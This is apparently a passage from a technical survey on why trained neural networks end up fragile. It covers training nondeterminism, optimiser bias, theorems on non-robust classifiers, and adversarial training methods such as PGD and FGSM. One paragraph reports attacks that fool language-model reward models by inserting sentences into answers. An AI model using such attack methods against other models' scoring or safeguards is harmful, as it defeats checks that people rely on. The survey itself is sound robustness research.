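Sharing the data added only 0.03, and sharing the run added another 0.17. The two lower figures are fairly high partly because some prompts are easy or hard for almost any model to refuse. When the researchers removed such common effects from a subset of the prompts, the advantage of sharing a run grew from 0.21 to 0.53.

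The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for about 49 per cent of the variation in the average failure rate, compared with 32 per cent for the pretraining run and 19 per cent for the safety-training seed. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the data runs from 12 to 70 per cent. An engineer can therefore influence the failure rate by choosing the data, but has much less influence over which inputs cause a failure. Which inputs cause a failure matters a great deal when a property must hold for all inputs of some kind.

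It is also hard to tell from a single run whether a change has lowered the failure rate. When Chang and colleagues compared two data sets using one model from each, the ranking disagreed with the average of six models per data set in 23.4 per cent of cases. An engineer who changes the data, trains once and sees fewer failures may just have had a lucky run.

### Why the same seed can give a different model

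Fixing the seed does not make two runs identical on ordinary hardware. Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends at 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101.

Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in training, split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes. The order in which the partial results combine can depend on the model of processor, the number of processors and the software, and a different order can change the result. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes of different results. Some hardware rounds once when it multiplies and adds, and some rounds twice. Processors also differ in whether they treat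 extremely small numbers as zero, and the same seed produces different random numbers on different devices.

Chang and colleagues measured what this does to a finished model. They repeated one pretraining run twice with the original seed, data order and starting weights, but on their own GPUs. After safety training, models from different runs in this set of three had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds on the same data and 0.985 for models that shared a single run. Keeping the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between 0.814 and 0.985. Even the two repeats, which used the same kind of hardware, had a correlation of only 0.851 with each other. Sharing only the data order with another run made no detectable difference. Neither did sharing only the starting weights, although these fully determined the result in the two-weight example.

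It may seem odd that rounding in the last digit can have such an effect. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, explain it by treating training as one operation T applied over and over:

final weights = T(T(… T(w₀) …))

Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so a small difference can grow. To test this, researchers removed all randomness from training. They copied a network, changed one copy slightly and trained both on the same batches in the same order. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the two copies reach different solutions.

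They judged this mainly by the *loss barrier*. To measure it, they averaged the two networks' final weights in varying proportions and found the largest amount by which the training loss of the averaged network exceeded the corresponding average of the two networks' losses. A high barrier means that the networks lie in separate low-loss regions. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes a network's weights but not the function it computes, so the researchers also tried lining up the two networks' units. This did not lower the barriers. The copies also processed the same images differently in their later layers, which suggests real differences in what they had learned.

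A barrier is still only indirect evidence about a property. In the two-weight example, there is no barrier between (1, 1) and (4, −2), because every mixture of the two pairs adds up to 2, yet only one pair meets the limit. Kwok and colleagues did not measure local robustness, so we can't infer from their result how much it differed between the copies.

The sensitivity was greatest at the start of training and fell quickly. The same small changes had much less effect after 0.5 per cent of training, and halfway through, only very large changes mattered. Larger batches, a slower initial rise in the learning rate and a wider, shallower network all made training more stable. Using Adam, a popular optimiser, or penalising large weights made it less stable. None of the settings tried, alone or combined, removed the sensitivity at the start. Engineers can thus influence how much chance matters. Aviation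 guidance includes an objective on the stability of the learning algorithm.

Starting from a pretrained network helped much more, although not reliably. Networks already trained on one task were far more stable when they learned another, but some language models became less stable during fine-tuning if they had been pretrained for longer.

### What exact repetition would give

Engineers can eliminate run-to-run variation, but this makes training slower. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that every step gives the same result, bit for bit, on several kinds of processor. They fixed the order of every sum, imposed one rule for rounding and for very small numbers, and computed each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. They also made the order of the training text independent of the number of machines. Anyone can repeat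 a single step on a home computer and compare the result with the published one. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model and one of the leading Chinese ones, as deterministic from end to end.

The main purpose of *OPEN-1B* is auditing. Outsiders who can repeat each step can confirm that the published data and settings produced the published weights, with nothing added in secret. This is valuable, but it doesn't establish what the weights will do. In the two-weight example, the run from (3, −3) repeats exactly and violates the limit of 0.2 every time.

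Being able to repeat a run exactly also helps only while everything stays the same, because it doesn't guarantee that similar settings lead to similar models. Engineers usually retrain because they need to change something, for example to correct a wrong label, account for a new sensor or add a missing kind of example. If changing one weight can lead a run to a different solution, changing the data may do so too, and what the engineer learned about the old model may not hold for the new one.

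An engineer can also train several models from different seeds, check each for the property and keep one that passes. If one run in five produces a model with the property, this takes five runs on average, and exact repetition lets the engineer recreate the chosen model later. Only the check gives assurance that the model has the property, so the engineer needs a way to verify it in the finished network. The method also fails if no run produces the property, which is likely when the loss or the data favor models without it.

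### Choosing an optimiser for the solution it finds

A more hopeful view is that engineers have neglected one of their best settings, the choice of optimiser. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers mostly judge optimisers by speed, although different optimisers also reach different kinds of solution. It proposes designing optimisers for the properties of the solution, even if training is somewhat slower.

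Many optimisers fit a general form of the update rule:

w ← w − η·P·g

The matrix P, called a *preconditioner*, rescales and combines the slopes before the step. If P is the identity matrix, this is plain gradient descent. Adam in effect uses a diagonal P, which gives each weight its own step size. Shampoo uses a P with entries off the diagonal, so it also accounts for how a change in one weight affects the slope of another.

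Pascanu and colleagues compared these methods on forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. They trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a set of handwritten digits, one after another. They started every optimiser from the same weights and tuned each one separately. After the last task, networks trained with Shampoo had the best accuracy on all three tasks, averaged over ten seeds. In a related test, the network learned the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, even at a lower learning rate, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. They suggest that Shampoo wastes less movement of the weights, so each task occupies less of the network and interferes less with the others.

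Their other example is sparsity, where most weights are close to zero and can be deleted. The preconditioner multiplies each weight's step by |w|^β, with β greater than 0. Small weights then take tiny steps and stay small unless they must grow for the loss to fall. In the two-weight model, plain gradient descent from (0.1, 0.2) ends at (0.95, 1.05). With β = 2 and a small learning rate, the run ends near (0.18, 1.82), where one weight is about ten times the other. Both solutions have zero loss, and the engineer has chosen between them by changing only the optimiser.

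This gives the engineer control over the kind of solution, which weakens the claim that gradient descent decides everything the loss doesn't specify. Architecture determines which functions a network can express, and Pascanu and colleagues point out that the optimiser further restricts which of them training can reach. If we could prove that an optimiser never reaches weights that violate a property, we would know before training that the property will hold. This is easy to prove for the two-weight model started at (0, 0), because plain gradient descent keeps the two weights equal.

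So far, the evidence for deep networks shows only tendencies. The experiments used small networks and simple images, and the paper compares its examples to thought experiments. An optimiser chosen for one property may do nothing for another, or make it worse. For example, the run with β = 2 that starts at (3, −3) ends near (4.30, −2.30), where the output can move by 0.66, compared with 0.6 under plain gradient descent.

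One objection to Pascanu and colleagues' proposal is that the same bias could often come from rewriting the model's weights in another form, as the method that inspired their sparsity example did. They accept this, but think some biases are easier to build into the optimiser, especially when a large pretrained model already has a fixed architecture. Another objection is that designers should rely on the data alone and not build in biases. They reply that every optimiser already has biases, so it is better to understand them and choose.

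That answer is persuasive, but using it to make a network robust requires knowing which solutions the common optimisers favour. For some simple networks, theorems show that these optimisers favour fragile solutions.

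## Why ordinary training often produces fragile networks

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. A network is fragile if most of its inputs can be altered this way. For certain kinds of data, mathematicians have proved that gradient descent leads to a fragile network even though a robust one would fit the data equally well. The ordinary loss has no term for robustness, so it doesn't favor either network.

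### A bias towards small weights

The loss in the two-weight example could reach zero, but the usual losses for classifiers never do. If the classes are +1 and −1 and the sign of f_w(x) is the network's answer, the exponential loss for one example is e^(−y·f_w(x)), where y is the correct class. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, larger outputs still reduce the loss, so the weights keep growing while their proportions settle. In the networks discussed here, these proportions alone determine every answer, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of any output.

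Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) worked out which proportions training can approach. They studied *gradient flow*, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough, the weights line up with a candidate solution to this problem:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y·f_w(x) ≥ 1 for every training example (x, y)

A candidate solution meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the best one. Training is therefore implicitly biased towards fitting the data with small weights.

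For a linear classifier, f_w(x) = w·x, a bias toward small weights improves robustness. The distance from x to the boundary between the classes is |w·x| / ‖w‖, so keeping |w·x| at 1 or more for every training example while making ‖w‖ small pushes the boundary away from those examples. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) showed that in a network with one hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output), the same bias can instead bring the boundary close to the training examples.

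### Robust networks that training misses

A version of their simplest example has 3,200 training points, each a list of 10,000 numbers. Each point has 100 in one position and zero everywhere else, and no two points have the 100 in the same position. Half the points are labeled +1 and half are labeled −1. The network has one ReLU unit per training point, which adds to the output if the point's label is +1 and subtracts from it if the label is −1.

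Suppose each unit computes ReLU(0.02·x_j − 1), where x_j is the input coordinate that corresponds to the unit's own point. The unit outputs 1 at that point and is well below its threshold at every other point. A change shorter than 50 can't switch the right unit off or any other unit on, so the network is robust.

The units could also compute ReLU(0.01·x_j). The outputs at the training points stay the same, but all the other units are now at their threshold. Adding 0.125 to the input in each of the 1,600 positions that belong to the opposite class raises each of those units by only 0.00125. These increases total 2, which moves the output from 1 to −1. The change to the input has length 5. This network has smaller weights than the robust one, so it does better on the minimisation problem, but it is ten times easier to fool.

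The theorem proves that training ends at a fragile network in a general class of cases, because it covers every candidate solution. The comparison alone does not prove this. The theorem assumes one hidden layer of ReLU units, inputs with d values and length √d, a fixed share of examples in each class, and training points that are close to perpendicular. The number of training points m can be at most (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)), where p is the largest inner product between two of them. Under these conditions, a single change with a length of order √(d/m) flips the trained network's answer at every training point, while another network exists that withstands changes of order √d. The result holds for any number of units and any starting weights, provided the loss becomes small. The same change works on every network that gradient flow might reach, which fits the common observation that a change made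 to fool one network often fools others.

The theorem applies only when there are fewer examples than input values, and it covers only the training points. In experiments with up to 1,000 input values and about 32,000 examples, Vardi and colleagues found that one small change still flipped the network's classification of at least 92 per cent of the examples. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units hardly affected how large the change had to be.

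*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both restrictions for data that come in clusters. The inputs lie around k centres of length √d, with random noise, and each cluster belongs to one class. The centres are nearly perpendicular, both classes have a fixed share of the clusters, and there are at least k·ln²(d) training examples. Gradient flow then approaches a network that classifies almost all new examples correctly, even if it has far more weights than training examples, so the implicit bias is helpful in that respect. But changing an input by a distance of order √(d/k) is enough to flip almost all of those answers, while a network with one unit per cluster withstands changes of √d/8.

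If the clusters are tight, a much cruder method, copying the label of the nearest training example, is also robust to changes of order √d. The training data therefore contain the information a classifier needs to be robust, but gradient flow on this network does not use it.

### One hundred clusters

A worked case shows where the gap comes from. Take 100 clusters with mutually perpendicular centres μ₁ to μ₁₀₀, each of length 100. The first 50 belong to the class +1 and the rest to −1. One classifier adds up the centres with their signs and takes the sign of

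s(x) = u·x, where u = (μ₁ + … + μ₅₀) − (μ₅₁ + … + μ₁₀₀)

At μ₁, every term but one is zero because the centres are perpendicular, so s(μ₁) = μ₁·μ₁ = 10,000. The length of u is √(100 × 100²) = 1,000. The distance from μ₁ to the boundary is therefore 10,000 / 1,000 = 10.

The change −u/100 achieves this by removing a hundredth of each positive centre and adding a hundredth of each negative one. The input now contains 0.99 of μ₁, −0.01 of each of the other 49 positive centres and 0.01 of each of the 50 negative ones, so the score is 10,000 × (0.99 − 0.49 − 0.50) = 0. Any further step in the same direction flips the answer. Each of the 100 parts of the change has length 1, and because they are perpendicular, the whole change has length √100 = 10.

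The other classifier finds the nearest centre and gives its class. Any two centres are √(100² + 100²) ≈ 141 apart. The smallest change to μ₁ that could change the answer moves it halfway to a negative centre, about 71 away, where the two centres are equally close. Both classifiers are right at every centre, but the nearest-centre classifier is seven times as robust.

With K clusters and centres of length r, the figures are r/√K and r/√2. They are equal for two clusters, and the gap between them grows with the number of clusters.

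Li, Pan and colleagues proved in *Feature Averaging* (2024) that gradient descent with ordinary, finite steps produces the summing kind of classifier. In their network, half of the hidden units add to the output and half subtract from it, and only the hidden layer learns. The weights of the adding units end up close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and those of the subtracting units end up close to a multiple of the sum of the negative centres. When μ₁ is changed by −u/100, the two sums balance at 5,000 each, so the length of 10 holds for this network too.

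Ordinary training often produces fragile networks because nothing confines a unit to one cluster. Each positive example that activates a positive unit pulls the unit's weights towards that example, and the loss falls no matter which unit responds.

The theorem covers finite training times, starting at roughly 1/η steps and lasting for a number of steps that grows exponentially with √k. Its other conditions are strict. The centres must be exactly perpendicular, the starting weights tiny, and the number of input values at least of order k¹⁰. For 100 clusters this would mean about 10²⁰ input values, ignoring constants. Li and colleagues chose these conditions to make the calculations manageable. In an experiment with 10 clusters and 3,072 input values, the units averaged the centres as predicted.

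### Different labels or different units

The same paper shows that gradient descent can produce a robust network if the training labels identify each example's cluster as well as its class. Each unit then learns the direction of a single cluster centre, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands changes of order √d. Li and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly, so the labels alone do not guarantee robustness. It also depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent, which here leads to the robust network.

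The researchers tested the idea on ResNet-18 networks. Some learned only whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, while others learned all ten digits and then answered the same question. The networks that learned all ten digits resisted attacks better. The same happened with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, when the researchers merged the classes into two groups of five. This agrees with the theory, though richer labels could also help for other reasons.

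Changing the units works as well. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced ReLU(w·x) with

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

For p greater than 1, this shrinks a unit's response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. Suppose p = 3, there is one unit per cluster, and we rescale the 100 centres to length 1. After the change that made the summing classifier fail, the correct cluster's unit still contributes 0.99³ ≈ 0.97, while the 50 opposing units together contribute 50 × 0.01³ = 0.00005, so their small responses no longer add up to a large one.

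Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient flow would find such a network without any adversarial examples. A year later, they proved this for p greater than 2 in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025). The proof assumes tight clusters with perpendicular centres, equally many examples from each cluster, small and balanced starting weights and a squared-error loss. They also proved that no classifier can reliably withstand a change of 0.707 on these data (the 71 in the example), so the trained network is nearly as robust as possible. In their experiment with 20 clusters, ordinary ReLU networks with two and four layers were fragile, and so was a network that used tanh, another common unit.

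This is the strongest evidence that gradient descent is not the only cause. The fragility comes from the optimiser, the units, the labels and the data together. An engineer who knows how the data are arranged can choose units that suit that arrangement, but nobody has a comparable description of how photographs or text are arranged.

### Fragile features that predict the answer

A rival explanation puts the cause in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a *feature* as any function g that turns an input into a number. With E for the average over the data, a feature is

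useful if E[y·g(x)] > 0

robustly useful if E[the smallest y·g(x + δ) over the allowed changes δ] > 0

A useful feature is *non-robust* if it helps classify ordinary inputs but a small change to the input can make it point to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues argue that photographs contain many such features that people cannot see, and that ordinary training picks them up because it rewards anything that predicts the label.

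Their main experiment tests whether these patterns are predictive. For each training image, the researchers picked a class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it with that class. An image that plainly shows a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images, and it achieved good accuracy on unaltered images with correct labels. The visible content of the training images no longer predicted their labels, so the network must have learned from patterns in the invisible alterations, and those patterns must also occur in natural images.

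In a companion experiment, the researchers built images that kept only the features a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a considerably robust network. When they repeated the procedure with the features an ordinary network used, the resulting network had almost no robustness. This shows that the data can determine whether ordinary training produces a robust network. It is not an easy remedy, though, because making the data required a network that was already robust, which the researchers got through adversarial training.

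The two accounts are largely compatible. In the example with 100 clusters, the score s(x) is a useful feature because it gives the right class at every centre, but it is non-robust for changes longer than 10. A unit that switches on only near one positive centre is a robustly useful feature. The data contain both features, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

The two explanations differ on whether a robust network must be less accurate. In the cluster theorems, a robust network exists that is just as accurate, but training fails to find it. If photographs contain predictive patterns that are inherently fragile, however, a network that ignores them loses useful information, which better units or labels would not restore. The experiment with random labels supports the existence of such patterns in photographs, but does not show how much accuracy a network would lose without them.

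Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention examples that Nakkiran built without using any predictive pattern. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue that examples that rely on non-robust features and examples that don't are separate weaknesses, and they propose a way to measure how much an attack relies on these features. Researchers also dispute how useful the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested whether they remain useful when networks learn by methods that don't use labels. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), it found that they do not. *Natural Jammers* also identifies unaltered test images on which non-robust features mislead ordinary networks, so that robust networks do better.

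Another line of research links fragility to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) varied the amount of overlap in toy models and found that more overlap generally made them easier to fool, because small changes to many features accumulated into a large change in one, much as in the summing classifier. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found related effects in vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, and concluded that superposition is enough to cause fragility but may not be necessary for it.

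### How many weights a smooth fit needs

Networks may be fragile because they are too small. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that fitting noisy data smoothly, meaning with a small Lipschitz bound, takes many more weights than just fitting the data.

The argument compares how unlikely a smooth function is to fit with how many functions a network offers. It assumes that the inputs have d values and satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any smooth function is close to its average on almost all of them. Such a function can take clearly different values on two large groups of inputs only if L is large, since the smaller group has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). To fit n noisy labels, the function has to be lucky about n times over, which has a probability of about e^(−nd/L²). A network with P weights of moderate size offers roughly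 e^P distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if P is at least about nd/L². Rearranged, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives

L ≥ √(nd / P)

About n weights can be enough to fit n examples, but keeping L at a fixed level takes about n × d. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, that would be about 154 million weights. This figure is only a rough guide, because photographs do not spread out in all directions as the theorem assumes. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) are part of continuing work to establish such laws under other assumptions.

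The law sets a minimum size for a robust network, but a larger network may still be fragile. Frei and colleagues point out that their networks stay fragile at any width. The law is also consistent with small robust networks for clustered data, because its argument depends on noise in the labels and the cluster labels have none. With 10,000 input values, a robust network for the 100 clusters needs only 100 units and about a million weights, no matter how many examples there are.

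### Robustness as a by-product

Ordinary training sometimes produces unplanned robustness. The ACAS Xu network that Katz and colleagues tested had some local robustness, although it was trained only to imitate the table. But it had only five inputs, so many small changes could add up much less than they can in an image.

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a favourable case, a network with two ReLU units trained on two points, −1 and 1, in opposite classes. Once the network classifies both points correctly, gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, the most robust position, but slowly. The boundary's position equals a constant set by the starting weights, divided by a sum of weights that grows only like ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the boundary's distance from 0 therefore means squaring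 the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to be no faster but have not proved this. The slow rate does little harm if the starting weights happen to put the boundary near 0.

Larger models often cope better with disturbances that were not chosen to cause harm. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the average success rate of six kinds of disturbance, including random noise, masks and common image damage, fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. The rate was nearly 50 per cent for ResNet-50 and under 15 per cent for the much larger DINOv2-G. This helps in practice, but local robustness concerns the worst change within a limit, and random changes rarely come close to the worst one. In the example with 100 clusters, a random change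 of length 10 would almost never flip the summing classifier, because the change would have to point almost exactly along −u.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. It classified 94.78 per cent of test images correctly, but it classified none correctly under a worst-case attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of the pixel's range.

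They attribute this to the large number of images that a network confidently places in each class. For the same network, the set of images it confidently classifies as cats extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class vary in only about 20. A set that large passes close to almost every image. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust. This correlation doesn't show that smaller sets cause robustness, since making a network robust would also remove many of the strange images from the set.

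The measurements also cover CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images and captions. Its corresponding sets filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, and they were as large for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". CLIP still had the geometry associated with fragility, despite much more training data and a different training objective.

### Beyond one hidden layer

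The theorems about fragility cover networks with one hidden layer and artificial data. Nobody has proved the same for the deep networks in common use, and the evidence that feature averaging occurs in them is indirect. Li and colleagues replaced the last layer of a trained ResNet-18 with the small network from their theory and trained only the end of the resulting network. The new units averaged the classes when trained with two labels and separated them when trained with ten. So the theory may describe the last layers of a deep network, after earlier layers have sorted the images into clusters.

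*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses clusters of this kind inside pretrained models to build classifiers with robustness guarantees. A guarantee about these internal values carries over to the image only if the earlier layers do not greatly magnify small changes to the image.

The evidence for language models is experimental, and larger models have not been reliably more robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked three reward models, which are language models that score answers. The models had 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and were trained on 26 million comparisons, without adversarial training as far as the researchers knew. Inserting sentences into an answer fooled the larger models more often, and the 3-billion-weight model was generally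 the most robust. Letting a model compute for longer before it answers does not reliably make it robust either. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation could improve results on ordinary inputs without improving them under attack. It helped against attacks when training had already taught the model to apply security instructions to unfamiliar inputs.

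## Adversarial training: robustness produced by the training run

The ordinary loss has no term for robustness, and *adversarial training* adds one. During training, the computer alters each input to raise the loss as much as it can within a set limit. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input. Networks trained this way withstand such alterations far better than ordinary ones. But nobody can tell from the design how robust a network will be, and some runs gain robustness and then lose it.

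### A loss for the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

w* = the w that minimises the average of [the largest L(f_w(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

The inner problem is to find the most harmful allowed change δ to each input. The outer problem is to find weights for which even that change does little harm. If the inner maximum is low enough for an example, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it, so the network has classification robustness at that example.

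The two-weight example shows what this adds. If each input may again shift by up to 0.1, the largest squared error on the training example is

(|w₁ + w₂ − 2| + 0.1·(|w₁| + |w₂|))²

The first part is the ordinary error, and the second is how far the output can move. The ordinary loss is zero at both (1, 1) and (4, −2), but the worst-case loss is 0.04 at (1, 1) and 0.36 at (4, −2).

Deep networks have no such formula, and finding the exact maximum is NP-hard. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

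δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇ₓL(f_w(x + δ), y)))

The gradient here contains one slope per input value instead of one per weight. Only its sign is used, so every input value moves by the same amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. Clipping brings any value that has moved further than ε back to that limit.

### One training step

Suppose the weights are (4, −2), where ordinary gradient descent stops because the slopes are zero. PGD starts from a small random change, δ = (0.02, 0.01). The output is 2.06, slightly too high, and raising x₁ and lowering x₂ would increase it further. With α = 0.05, PGD therefore moves δ to (0.07, −0.04), then to (0.10, −0.09) and then to (0.10, −0.10), where clipping stops it. On the altered input (1.1, 0.9), the output is 2.6 and the loss is 0.36, the true maximum. Without the random start, the error and all the slopes would have been zero, so PGD would have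 stayed at the original input.

The computer next takes an ordinary descent step on the weights, using the altered input. The slopes are 1.32 and 1.08, so with η = 0.1 the weights move to (3.868, −2.108). The difference between the weights shrinks from 6 to 5.976, whereas in ordinary training it never changed. The computer then runs a new attack against the new weights. If η is small, training ends near (2, 0), where an attack can move the output by 0.2, compared with 0.6 at the start.

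The weight step treats the altered input as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on their experiments, in which the loss under attack fell steadily.

Adversarial training uses the same architecture as ordinary training, so the architecture does not show whether a network is robust. The training settings are not enough to tell either. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) repeated an earlier form of adversarial training that needs less computation, using ten random seeds on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. On average, the networks correctly classified 34.58 per cent of test images under attack, with a standard deviation of 36.06 percentage points. Some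 runs must have produced quite robust networks and others very fragile ones.

### Results on CIFAR-10

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Attacks on CIFAR-10 may usually change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Under this limit, the ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested scored zero. In 2017, an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack and 87.3 per cent on unaltered images.

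RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now tests published networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved forms of PGD. It also records a lower score if somebody finds a more effective attack. In April 2026, the top entry was still a network from 2024, with an accuracy of 73.71 per cent under attack and 93.68 per cent on unaltered images.

That network came from a study of how robustness grows with scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the results to formulas such as

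loss = A/Nᵖ + B/D^q + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become. The formulas helped the researchers use computation better. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million weights beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The record itself required 300 million synthetic images.

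The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024. The forecast extrapolates far beyond the record run, which used a little over 10²¹ operations, and a better training method could change the forecast.

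Part of the remaining error may come from requiring the network to keep the original label after any change within the limit. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the record network, and they often got them wrong too. If they had classified all the other images correctly, they would have averaged about 90 per cent on the full test. The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer showed the labelled class, and some clearly showed a different one. A change of 8/255 can therefore alter what a small picture shows, and a network that keeps the original label is then wrong. Without those 727 images, the record network's robust accuracy is 79.49 per cent. Three people from one team are a small sample, but their results suggest that full robustness at this limit is not desirable.

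### Robust overfitting

Longer training usually does little harm to an ordinary network's test accuracy, but it can greatly reduce the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained one. Rice, Wong and Kolter discovered this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), when they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout the run. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8 per cent soon after the 100th epoch (pass through the training data), when the learning rate first dropped, and fell to 48.6 per cent by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, it fell from 37.3 to 14.5 per cent.

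The loss on attacked training images kept falling. The network got better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Rice and colleagues call this *robust overfitting*. It appeared on four image datasets and with several training methods, and lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent it. Larger networks were more robust overall, but their robustness also ended well below its peak.

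One explanation is a shortage of data. Robust learning can require many more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple theoretical models. Another is that the network memorises noise in the training images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) followed test images that the network classified robustly when its robustness peaked but not at the end of training. By the end, the network still classified the unaltered images correctly, but much smaller changes fooled it. The size of the limit also affects robust overfitting, which was mild at 2/255 and more severe at larger limits in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025).

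The simplest remedy is *early stopping*. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked the network on them during the run and kept the version that did best. For a smaller network, this gave a robust accuracy of 53.1 per cent, almost equal to that of the version that did best on the test set. Penalising large weights gave 44.8 per cent at the end of training, and two ways of varying the training images gave about 51 per cent. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images did clearly better, reaching 59.8 per cent with images that an ordinary network had labelled.

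Early stopping also accounted for some apparent progress. Plain PGD training, stopped at the right moment, matched TRADES, a newer method that had seemed considerably better. TRADES had seemed better partly because its network was saved at peak robustness, while the PGD network was trained past its peak.

Some researchers think the training objective causes robust overfitting. In the usual formulation, the attack raises the same loss that training lowers, but that loss is only a proxy for classification errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, instead designs the attack to cause misclassification directly, and reports that this eliminated robust overfitting in its experiments.

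### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD is expensive because every attack step requires another gradient computation. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε, which makes adversarial training much cheaper. It can also fail abruptly. Wong and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked each result with 50-step PGD:

| Training attack | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
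|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
| Random start, one step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| Random start, one step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| Random start, one step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

The networks that scored zero had been fairly robust earlier in training. Wong and colleagues named this sudden loss of robustness *catastrophic overfitting*. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records one case at around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent, so testing with FGSM alone would have shown a large improvement.

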